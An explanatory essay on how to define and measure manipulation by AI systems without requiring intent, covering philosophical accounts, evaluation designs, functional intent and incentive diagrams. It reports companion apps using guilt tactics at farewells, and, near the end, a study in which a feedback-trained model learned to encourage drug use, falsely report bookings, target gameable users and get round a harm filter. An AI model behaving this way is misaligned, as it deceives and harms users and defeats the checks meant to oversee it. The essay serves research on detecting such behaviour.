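# Defining manipulation by AI systems without relying on intent

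## What manipulation is, and why intent is a difficulty for AI

In everyday use, manipulation means getting people to think, feel or do something by means other than good reasons or force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. They include the guilt trip, nagging, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that covers all ten. Some describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, others as trickery, and others as pressure short of force.

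Most of this work was about human manipulators. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are now used to sell products, give advice and keep people company, and developers have begun to test them for manipulation before release. Many of the definitions used in these tests come from the earlier work and require the manipulator to have intent, but people disagree about whether language models have intentions.

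### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a man wants his sister to lend him money. If he shows her his payslips and a repayment plan, he is using rational persuasion. He gives her facts and reasons, and he succeeds only if they hold up when she examines them.

If a man threatens to tell his sister's employer about her old conviction unless she pays, he coerces her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) follows the philosopher Allen Wood in defining coercion as limiting a target's acceptable choices to one. The target is the person whose beliefs, feelings or choices someone influences, here the sister. The threat works because she still reasons well under coercion.

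If he tells her that his landlord will evict him on Friday, even though he has paid the rent, he deceives her, because he is trying to make her believe something he knows is false.

Now suppose he sighs about everything he gave up for her when they were young, so that she feels too guilty to ask about repayment. He has told no lie and made no threat, but most people would say he is manipulating her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. The paper treats deception as one kind of manipulation, as do Carroll and colleagues, who add that true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants a friend to miss a flight can talk about recent plane crashes.

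Nudging changes how options are presented without removing any of them or changing their cost. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level. Some evidence also suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Whether nudges are manipulative is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on which of the psychological mechanisms behind them make them so.

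Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion the demarcation problem. Some of the philosophers they survey place manipulation and coercion on one scale, so a strong enough guilt trip could count as coercion. Manipulation is also hard to separate from persuasion. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may work on smokers' feelings without giving them new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues face this difficulty when they measure how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to a model. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" because the change may come from manipulative cues or from ordinary persuasive ones.

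### Whose intent?

The word "deliberately" in the DeepMind definition implies someone who deliberates, and other recent definitions rely on similar assumptions. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for manipulation in multi-turn conversations. It defines manipulation as covert influence that steers people toward "the manipulator's predefined goals". When a language model writes the words, it is unclear who the manipulator is.

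The intent to manipulate could belong to the developer that trained the model, the operator that deploys it and writes its standing instructions (the system prompt), the user who types the requests, or the model itself. If one of them has this intent, it does not follow that the others do. For example, a user may have manipulative aims that neither the developer nor the operator shares, or either company may aim to manipulate the user.

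Even the intentions of the people behind an AI system are hard to establish from outside. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted with popular companion apps and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with one of six tactics, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user would miss something. Most of the firms earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so longer chats make them money. The researchers hypothesise that firms may embed the tactics on purpose, but a transcript cannot show whether they did. A designer may have written the guilt appeal into the system prompt, or training may have produced it without anyone intending it.

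Attributing intent to the model raises a different problem. Jongepier and Klenk describe a "general intentionality requirement", under which only something that can form intentions and act on them can manipulate. If software cannot do this, a model is at most a tool that a person uses to manipulate. A functional definition of intent can avoid this problem by defining intent by how a system selects its actions, without making claims about consciousness or human-like mental states. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) instead treats manipulation as a property of a model's outputs and makes no claim about the model's intentions or beliefs.

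### Instructed, goal-only and unprompted manipulation

How much difficulty the missing intent causes depends on the model's instructions. In instructed manipulation, a user or operator tells the model to manipulate someone, and it does. In goal-only manipulation, they give the model a persuasive goal but do not tell it to manipulate, and it manipulates anyway. In unprompted manipulation, the model manipulates without having been given a persuasive goal or told to manipulate. A reward during training does not count as an instruction, so a model that learned guilt appeals because they earned high ratings still manipulates unprompted.

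Experimenters already build tests roughly along these lines. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, generated conversations in which a chatbot was told to showcase manipulation tactics, to persuade a simulated user towards some goal, or simply to be helpful, so each kind has its own condition. Other designs cover fewer of the kinds. Akbulut and colleagues compare "explicit steering", where the prompt directs the model to use particular manipulative cues, with "non-explicit steering", where the model has a covert goal, no direction to use the cues and an instruction not to deceive. They think the second condition shows the model's more intrinsic propensity, meaning how often it behaves manipulatively under stated conditions. That interpretation is reasonable but limited, because the experimenters still gave the model a goal, so any manipulation it shows is of the goal-only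 kind. Yue and colleagues likewise give each model a primary objective that the simulated user cannot see.

Some prompts do not fit into a single kind. Zaman and colleagues use five versions of each system prompt, ranging from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission for it, which is weaker than an order to manipulate.

A definition based only on human intent covers instructed manipulation, because a person wanted the target manipulated and said so. It can be stretched to cover goal-only manipulation, since the operator at least wanted the sale or the vote and took no care over the means. But it misses every case of unprompted manipulation, because no person intended it. The developer may have wanted a popular product, the operator a friendly assistant and the user someone to talk to. These cases go uncounted even though the target reads the same sentences as in the other two kinds.

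A system can learn to manipulate through ordinary training, without its designers intending it. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The system can imitate human text that contains manipulation, or it can optimise for approval, clicks or watch time that manipulation happens to raise.

A defender of human intent might reply that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take sufficient care to keep it from manipulating, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among the possible answers. This would again cover some unprompted manipulation. But the classification would then depend on the company's diligence, so two models with identical behaviour could be classified differently because one developer was more careful. Someone testing the model without auditing the company could not classify it either way.

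### Four axes for a definition

Carroll and colleagues set out what a definition might use in place of human intent, or alongside it. They map the possibilities on four axes:

- Incentives: whether changing a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological state would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which is a version of functional intent.
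- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way in which the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: whether the influence damages the person, which on one account they review means that she would have been better off on balance without it.

This map lays out possible definitions without selecting one. If each axis is either required or not, it allows fifteen definitions, and more if definitions also differ on how covert or harmful the influence must be. The popular idea of impaired or bypassed reasoning, which is central to the DeepMind definition, has no axis of its own but appears under both covertness and harm.

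### What an assessor needs

Jongepier and Klenk observe that how much conceptual untidiness is acceptable depends on the definition's purpose. An assessor, whether at the developer or an outside body, needs a definition to decide whether and how often a model manipulates, usually before its public release. That definition can be imprecise about borderline cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a similar view of the law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: he doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, and he proposes a legal right against it that needs only an approximate definition.

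The definition has to cover the cases that matter, including manipulation that nobody asked for, and leave out harmless influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them. A test that flags a weather forecast for changing someone's plans would be useless.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that evaluation before release should focus mainly on the model's behaviour, because assessors can reliably capture it at that stage. They separate process harm, the wrong done by the manner of influence whether or not it succeeds, from outcome harm, the damage done when the influence changes what the target believes or does. Tests of process harm need only a record of what the model wrote. Outcome harm is much harder to test, because the tests require human participants and researchers cannot ethically do them real damage.

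These demands can conflict. Knowing what a model's training rewarded would help an assessor tell whether a behavior was learned or accidental, but an outside assessor may have only the outputs.

### Six test cases

The following invented cases give every definition the same material to work on.

- Case A. A user has a model write messages that make an elderly relative feel guilty until she hands over money. This is instructed manipulation, and the target is not the person using the model.
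- Case B. A company tells a model to sell a risky fund and says nothing about methods, and the model invents a deadline. The company wanted the sale but did not ask for the lie, so this is goal-only manipulation. False urgency is one of the 15 strategies that Yue and colleagues score.
- Case C. A developer trains a companion chatbot on user ratings. With no instruction to do so, the chatbot tells a departing user that it will be lonely. The farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected are the real counterpart, except that nobody outside the firms knows how those came about. Case C stipulates the cause, and the manipulation is unprompted.
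- Case D. A model produces one false claim of urgency by chance, with no pattern. Carroll and colleagues worry about accidents of this sort, which a definition without an intent condition may sweep in.
- Case E. A tutoring system orders exercises to build a student's confidence, as the student asked. Carroll and colleagues have a similar example with maths exercises, where the system has an incentive to change students' beliefs by design and would be useless if it did not act on it.
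- Case F. A developer trains a model only to imitate text, and the model reproduces a guilt trip from its data. Nothing in its training rewarded an effect on the reader.

Cases A, C and F all use guilt, and the model could produce much the same sentence in each. Cases B and D could likewise share a false deadline. The cases differ in what led the model to produce the sentence: a user's order in A, a sales goal in B, ratings in C, chance in D and imitation in F. An assessor cannot tell C from F by reading a single transcript. To tell B from D, an assessor must read many conversations and see whether the false urgency recurs when the model has something to sell.

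A workable definition should count A, B and C as manipulation and leave out E. D and F are harder to classify. False urgency can cost the target of D as much money as the target of B, but one accident is poor evidence of what the model will do next. The guilt trip in F may match the one in C word for word, but the model in F was never rewarded in training for keeping anyone in the conversation.

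## Whether manipulation requires intent

Many definitions of manipulation imply that an AI system cannot manipulate anyone. The argument has two premises:

- Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them.
- AI systems have no intentions.

It follows that AI systems cannot manipulate. If that is right, nothing the companion chatbot in case C writes to the user who is trying to leave is manipulation, and an assessor who calls its farewells manipulative is misusing the word.

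### Why intent seems necessary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes several definitions of manipulation that include intent but otherwise have little in common. Jason Hanna thinks manipulation makes the target's deliberation worse, and his definition requires the "intentional use of nonrational means". Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe manipulation as a kind of pressure, which they think the manipulator applies in a deliberate and calculated way.

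One reason to require intent is that people often affect each other by accident. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post by the philosophers who wrote the paper "Manipulative Machines", gives the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months and recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him any reason to want it, but has not manipulated him. The obvious explanation is that the stranger was not trying to do anything to Daniel.

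Intent can also turn an innocent act into a wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot avoid bumping into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The crowding does not excuse this bump, because he did it on purpose.

Wording alone may not show whether someone is manipulating. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. He doubts that anyone can reliably tell which without considering the motivation behind the words or how they came about. How the words came about is important for AI because one can ask how a model came to produce a sentence without assuming that it meant anything by it.

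### How much intent?

Philosophers who require intent disagree about what the manipulator has to intend. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives a demanding answer. He compares manipulation to adjusting three psychological levers, belief, desire and emotion, each of which has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. For Noggle, a manipulative action is an attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals.

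In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants her to give his preference more weight than it deserves on her night. He is not trying to give her a false belief, since she already knows what he prefers. Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt, so the sulking is manipulative even if Gretel ignores it, but only if Hansel is trying to influence her in this way.

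Some accounts in this family, including Noggle's, require the manipulator to regard the belief or emotion as faulty. A system with no views about which emotions are appropriate could not meet that condition. On other accounts, it is enough that the belief or emotion is faulty. Not every account requires an attempt, either. Anne Barnhill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, defines manipulation as "directly influencing" someone such that she falls short of the ideals, usually against her own interest. This definition does not include an attempt, so it could apply to software.

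Marcia Baron sets a weaker requirement, using the idea of *mens rea*, the legal term for the state of mind that makes an act a crime. On her account, it can be enough that the manipulator aims to get other people to do what the manipulator wants, even without being aware of that aim, and is reckless about how to do it. According to the Cardiff University post, most philosophers who work on manipulation accept a similar view, that the manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get the target to do something and shows too little concern for the target as an agent.

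In case B, the company wants customers to buy the risky fund and takes no care over how the model persuades them. On Baron's account, the company manipulates the customer who reads the invented deadline, but on Noggle's it does not, because it never tried to make anyone believe something false.

Kate Manne questions whether the intention behind manipulation has to be conscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The gifts make them feel guilty, and in Manne's telling that seems to be their purpose, although Joan has no conscious intention of causing guilt. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Young children raise a similar doubt because they sometimes seem manipulative before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

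Joan's case is a good reason to drop the requirement of conscious intent, but it does not show that something with no aims can manipulate, because Joan wants her relatives' attention. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can say that she has the intention and hides it from herself. They can also deny that Joan manipulates anyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### Designs that nobody chose

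Intention is harder to find in some software examples. In A/B testing, a website shows different versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. Klenk borrows an example from the design writer Harry Brignull, in which a tool runs the test and automatically installs the winning version. Suppose the winner makes a subscription so tiresome to cancel that many customers give up. The site's owner wanted more revenue and got it, so the effect was not an accident, but the owner did not choose the method and may not know about it.

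Klenk argues that accounts requiring an intention to trick people miss this case. Baron's account can still cover it, because the owner had an aim and was careless about the means. The example therefore counts against requiring an intention to trick people, but not against Baron's weaker requirement.

The Cardiff University post describes a harder case for Baron. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, and others find them repulsive but cannot stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this and expected the algorithm to find things people were already interested in.

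The engineer could be called reckless, but the viewers would see the same videos even if the engineer had taken every reasonable precaution. Nobody in the story would then have even the mixture of aim and recklessness that Baron describes. Case C is similar if its developer was careful. Klenk thinks this kind of manipulation, which emerges from a system's automated behaviour, may be a much greater risk than people using AI to manipulate on purpose.

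If manipulation requires intention and the Instagram algorithm has no intentions, then the algorithm does not manipulate its viewers, though we can still use "machine manipulation" as a useful but loose way of talking. Someone who thinks the algorithm does manipulate its viewers can deny that manipulation requires intention, or look for a sense in which the algorithm has intentions.

### Doing without intention

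The simplest reply is that manipulation is a certain kind of influence, whether or not anyone intends it. If the Instagram videos bypass the viewers' judgement, the algorithm manipulates them.

Daniel's case is a problem for this reply, because his desire to drink also bypassed his judgement. If intention does not explain why the stranger is innocent, something else must. The Cardiff University post therefore adds a condition about why the behaviour occurs, and Klenk looks at whether an aim to reveal reasons to the target explains the choice of method. Both conditions can apply to a system without a mind.

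### Functional intent

The other way to resist the argument is to say that AI systems can have functional intent, which depends only on how they select their actions. Carroll and colleagues use intent in this sense, but insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. They want the concept because a system does not always pursue what its training rewards. For example, it may have had too little data or training to learn that appeals to guilt work. They would use intent to identify the systems that reliably act on such an incentive.

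Under a formal definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action, roughly, if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected utility by its own estimate. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, minus any costs. Henry Ashton's definition, also formal, is based on criminal law. It says that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

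For example, suppose a fundraising system can send a donor one of two messages. A message designed to make her feel guilty wins a donation with probability 0.30 but carries a penalty of 0.02, perhaps because some donors complain. A plain message wins one with probability 0.20 and carries no penalty. If a donation is worth 1, the guilt-inducing message has an expected utility of 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, against 0.20 for the plain one, so the system sends the guilt-inducing message.

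Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intended to send the message, since it had an alternative and chose the better option. This does not establish that it intended to make the donor feel guilty, because the message may have worked for some other reason, such as suggesting an amount to give. Ashton's definition can address the guilt directly, but the answer then depends on what the system can observe. The system sees whether a donation arrives, but it may be unable to tell how the donor feels.

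Another test is to change the situation and see whether the system changes its choice. Suppose the donor will feel guilty whichever message she receives, and her guilt is what makes her more likely to give. The probability that she donates after the plain message is now also 0.30.

| Expected utility | Donor feels guilty only if the message makes her | Donor feels guilty anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing message | 0.28 | 0.28 |
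| Plain message | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When the donor already feels guilty, the system switches to the plain message. It had been giving up 0.02 to cause the guilt and stops when it no longer needs to, which indicates that it intended the guilt. If the guilt-inducing message had worked because it suggested an amount, the donor's existing guilt would have made no difference. The plain message would still be worth 0.20, and the system would keep sending the guilt-inducing one, with the guilt as a side effect.

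Carroll and colleagues describe a similar approach by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Kenton's group gives procedures for checking this by intervening on a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring intent in the same way, since a system's behaviour looks like the result of planning if the system adapts in ways that preserve or increase its influence on a person.

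The test gives a clear answer only if the guilt-inducing message carries some penalty for the system, but one smaller than the 0.10 by which guilt raises the chance of a donation. Without a penalty, both messages would be worth 0.30 to the system when the donor already felt guilty, and it might send either. An experimenter would then have to check whether the plain message had become equally good, rather than rely on the system's choice. The test also requires that the guilt-inducing message not make an already guilty donor more likely to give. If it raised that donor's chance of giving to 0.35, it would be worth 0.33 after the penalty, compared with 0.30 for the plain message, and the system would keep sending it. The test would then miss the intent, even though the message worked through guilt.

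### Testing a language model for intent

In the example, all the numbers are known. For a language model, an assessor would need to know what the model is selecting for in a conversation and how it predicts the reader would respond to each thing it might write. Carroll and colleagues point out that formal definitions of intent are hard to apply without access to this kind of information, which is usually implicit in language models. They see some promise in interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models.

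Even a good view of a system's internals might not be enough to identify intent. The system's concepts may differ from human ones, and it may have none that corresponds neatly to guilt, for example. Carroll and colleagues warn that its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's state of mind, even when it has that effect.

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by varying the prompt. For instance, she could give a model the same fundraising task in several hundred conversations with simulated donors. Half the donors say early on that they already feel guilty about not giving, and the other half say nothing about their feelings. If the model makes far fewer guilt appeals to the donors who say they feel guilty, this is some evidence that it was using the appeals to produce guilt.

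But imitation could produce the same pattern. Human fundraisers may also ease off once a donor feels bad, and a model trained on their messages could copy this without planning anything. The model in case F might therefore pass the test. Carroll and colleagues cite some evidence that language models learn to represent the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, although other researchers dispute it. If models do represent these states, it is hard to distinguish imitating someone who plans from planning.

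Training on user ratings may have led the chatbot in case C to mention its loneliness at every farewell. It would then do so even with users who already felt guilty about leaving, so the test would find no intent, although the chatbot makes the remark only because it worked on earlier users. If a developer retrained the chatbot on users who feel guilty whatever it says, the remark would earn no extra reward, and the chatbot might lose the habit. But this would show that the training process adapts, and it is unclear whether that counts as an intention of the chatbot.

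Functional intent is also not enough for manipulation. The tutoring system in case E may choose exercises because they build the student's confidence, and switch to others when those stop working. It then has functional intent to influence her, but she asked it to, and few people would call this manipulation. A definition that includes functional intent needs another condition to exclude the tutor. In case A, an assessor hardly needs the test for functional intent, because the user already states the aim in the request.

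None of this shows whether language models have intentions in the ordinary sense. According to Klenk, most people think AI systems lack them, although advances in generative AI have revived the debate. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists possible answers to the question of machine manipulation without choosing one. A critic can object that functional intent only redefines "intention", and that the original argument used the word in its ordinary sense.

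### Loose talk and the choice of a concept

Someone who accepts the argument still has to explain why so many people say that apps and chatbots manipulate them. One explanation is that these people mean the companies and engineers behind the software. The Cardiff University post rejects that explanation for the Instagram example, because the engineer was not trying to manipulate anyone.

Another explanation is that they are speaking loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense or have "manipulation-like" influences. This keeps the traditional concept intact and lets people go on talking as they do, but it does not help an assessor much. To decide which outputs are manipulation-like, she still needs a definition of the looser sense that excludes cases like Daniel's.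 A company could also dismiss her findings by saying that its chatbot manipulates people only in the looser sense.

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, who wrote "Manipulative Machines" (2022), ask which concept of manipulation would best serve the purposes people have for it. In the Cardiff University post, those purposes are to decide who is responsible for manipulation and its harms, and to prevent some of it. They argue that a concept that doesn't require intention serves these purposes because it lets people identify the algorithm itself as the manipulator. The relevant question is then whether the company took appropriate precautions before releasing it, not what particular engineers intended. They mean this literally, and conclude that algorithms "really can manipulate people".

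The traditional standard, which Klenk calls narrow, requires a concept of manipulation to capture all cases of manipulation and nothing else. A broader standard also considers the practical and moral effects of using the concept. He thinks the broader standard may favour leaving intention out of the concept, since future systems may profile people and write persuasive messages to them without human involvement. Calling such systems manipulative could also bring them under public scrutiny or regulation.

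The danger is that people, including companies that sell chatbots, will choose whichever definition suits their purposes. Klenk doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to choose between concepts, but he gives an example of a bad reason for changing one. If an AI system persuaded its users that covert influence and bypassing their reason were legitimate persuasion, designers should not simply revise their theory of manipulation to agree with those users.

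The purposes can also conflict. Someone deciding how much to blame an engineer needs to know what the engineer intended, while someone estimating how often a chatbot guilt-trips its users does not. If the choice of concept depends on its purpose, they may reasonably use different concepts of manipulation, as long as neither takes the other's results as an answer to their own question.

### Accidents

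A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can include behaviour that seems accidental. Carroll and colleagues construct a strict definition of this kind, which counts behaviour as manipulation if it is covert, harmful and something the system had an incentive to do. They then imagine a system that is exploring, that is, trying out actions, often at random, to learn which ones earn reward. The system takes a covert, harmful action that its objective would reward. The action meets every condition of the definition even though the system seems to have taken it by accident, so they conclude that the definition is somewhat too lax.

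Case D can have the same structure. Suppose a false deadline would have raised the model's reward in training, and the reader believes the deadline and buys something that leaves her worse off. A definition based on incentive, covertness and harm counts this as manipulation, even though the model produced the deadline by chance and may never do so again. A definition that also requires functional intent excludes it, because the model would have been just as likely to write the sentence if deadlines had no effect on readers.

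However, there may be other ways to exclude accidents. Carroll and colleagues exclude the exploring system because it does not behave this way consistently, and an assessor can measure consistency by running a model many times. People already rely on consistency when they are unsure of someone's intentions. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders as "consistent and frequent". The encyclopedia raises the question of what level of intention lies behind such behaviour, but describes it as counterintuitive to say that these patients cannot act manipulatively.

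Case D matters little if the assessor reports how often the model manipulates, because one false deadline in several thousand conversations hardly changes the rate. It matters more if a single instance is enough to fail the model, because she may then fail it for something it is unlikely to repeat.

Training can also turn an accidental remark into a regular one. The first time the chatbot in case C told a user that it would be lonely, it may have done so by chance. The user rated the conversation highly, and training made the remark more likely. By the thousandth farewell, the words were the same and the developer still had not intended them, but the remark was no longer an accident because training had rewarded it.

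## Definitions based on incentives

Under an incentive-based definition, a system manipulates a person if it changes their beliefs, feelings or choices in a way that its training would have rewarded. An assessor may be able to find out what the training rewarded even without knowing what the model intends. The definition does not require anyone to have wanted the result, so it can include manipulation that surprised the developer, the operator and the user.

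Carroll and colleagues note that some definitions of human manipulation similarly require the manipulator to benefit from what the target does. For a trained system, the benefit is a higher reward or a lower loss (the error score that training reduces). They add that an assessor has to look at the whole training setup, including the data, because the source of a behaviour may not be clear from the objective alone.

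### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find incentives by drawing the setup. Their causal influence diagrams consist of nodes joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. There are three types of node:

- A decision node is a choice the system makes, such as which posts to show. Arrows into it mark what the system knows when it chooses.
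- A structure node is any other variable that matters, such as the user's opinions.
- A utility node is what the system learns to maximise, such as clicks. No arrows leave it.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender chooses posts for a user. Its designers want it to win clicks by matching her interests, not by showing her polarising posts that make her clicks easier to predict. Their diagram of the example has an arrow from the posts to her clicks, which is harmless, but a second path runs from the posts to her opinions and from there to her clicks. Everitt and colleagues say the second path indicates an instrumental control incentive, because controlling her opinions is a means to more clicks. They prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on a variable if and only if a path runs from the decision through that variable to utility.

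Admitting an incentive is weaker than having one. If there is a path, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the real numbers may not. Without a path, no set of numbers would produce one.

Let U be the system's total utility, X the person's state, and X_d the state she would have been in if the system had made some other decision d. Under the full definition, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is some d for which changing X to X_d, while leaving every other effect of the system's decision the same, would alter its expected utility: E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

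### A recommender with two steps

Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts in sequence, and the first can be neutral or provocative. The provocative post yields less immediate reward but leaves her agitated, and agitated users click more.

| First post | Reward now | User afterwards | Reward at the next step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.0 | Calm | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Provocative | 0.8 | Agitated | 1.5 | 2.3 |

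A system that maximises the sum shows the provocative post, giving up 0.2 now for 0.5 later. In the formal test, we keep the provocative post and its 0.8 but make the user as calm as the neutral post would have left her. The total falls from 2.3 to 1.8, so the system has an incentive to control her mood. A system that maximises only the present step shows the neutral post, because it earns 1.0 rather than 0.8. Her later mood doesn't affect its reward, so the system has no incentive to change it.

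Many systems fall between these two because they discount future reward. If this recommender multiplies the next step's reward by some factor, it provokes the user whenever that factor is above 0.4, because half the factor then exceeds 0.2. If agitation lasted for ten more steps instead of one, the recommender would still provoke the user with a much lower factor, or with a much larger loss of immediate reward. More generally, Carroll and colleagues argue that longer horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate, since no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step. In a simulation of media recommendation, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) found that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, learned to shift the simulated users' preferences.

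Under the formal definition, a system can also have an incentive to control a user's mood even when it would not provoke her. Suppose agitated users yield only 1.1. Provocation then earns 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9, so the best policy is to stay neutral and earn 2.0. But a neutral post shown to a user who was already agitated would earn 2.1, so the system still has an instrumental control incentive on her mood. Everitt and colleagues' test identifies what would be useful to control, without subtracting the reward lost by controlling it. Under Carroll and colleagues' informal wording, a behaviour must increase the reward, so the system has no incentive to provoke her. Predicting what a system will do requires the informal version, which cannot be applied from the diagram alone because the diagram does not show how strong each incentive is.

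A short horizon also protects less than the example suggests. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that people read a post before deciding whether to like it, so a causal path runs from the post through the reader's mood to the like even when the system makes only one decision. Retraining can also bring back the longer path. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the population of users they learn from. They found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns, could expose a previously hidden incentive to change users. An engineer who keeps whichever one-step recommender earned the most last month could have a similar effect, because that recommender may be the one that happened to agitate people.

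### Removing and hiding incentives

A developer who finds an unwanted path can try to remove the incentive. The surest way is to limit what the system can do, for instance by letting the recommender show only neutral posts. Carroll and colleagues also mention heavy penalties for influence. A penalty of 0.4 for agitating the user would lower the value of provocation to 1.9 and make the neutral post the better choice. Ward and colleagues object that penalties leave the path in place and can create a new incentive to keep people as they are. A recommender that loses reward whenever a user's preferences depart from some baseline might try to stop the user from developing new interests. The baseline is also hard to choose.

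The alternative is to hide the incentive, so that the system still affects the user but does not take that effect into account. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user as she was at the start. The next step is then worth 1.0 whatever happens to her mood, and provocation yields 1.8 against 2.0. This works only if the model predicts the clicks of the uninfluenced user. A developer could train the model on how people respond to each post when they see that post on its own.

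*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops the same idea for a "delicate state", a part of the world that the system should not use as a means. In its toy example, a person stands on the short path to an agent's goal. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round.

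Hiding an incentive does not protect the user from side effects. If the provocative post earned 1.1 immediately, even a recommender that ignored her mood would show it, and she would be just as agitated. Ward and colleagues admit that path-specific objectives do nothing about echo chambers, for similar reasons. Everitt and colleagues' definition deliberately excludes side effects, so a definition of manipulation built on it would not count this recommender as manipulative. Excluding side effects seems right for the stranger who set off Daniel's craving for a drink and gained nothing from it, but less so for a company that knows about the side effect and keeps the recommender running.

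### Training a language model on thumbs-up ratings

The recommender's incentive is easy to see because the example states it in advance. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would find such an incentive on its own. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards the conversations the simulated users rated best and away from those rated worst. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

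In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage theft, violence and drug use. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a reply telling a man with a methamphetamine addiction that he needed a small hit to get through the working week. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users could not see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, and when they asked about politics, it learned to agree with them more and more strongly.

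At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win a good rating from them. The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while treating the other 98% much as before. In the main version, this information implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not require those cues.

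The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users). The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. In Carroll's example, it told a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival that watching so many subtitles could be tiring. The filter had blocked one way of getting a good rating, but users still disliked hearing about errors.

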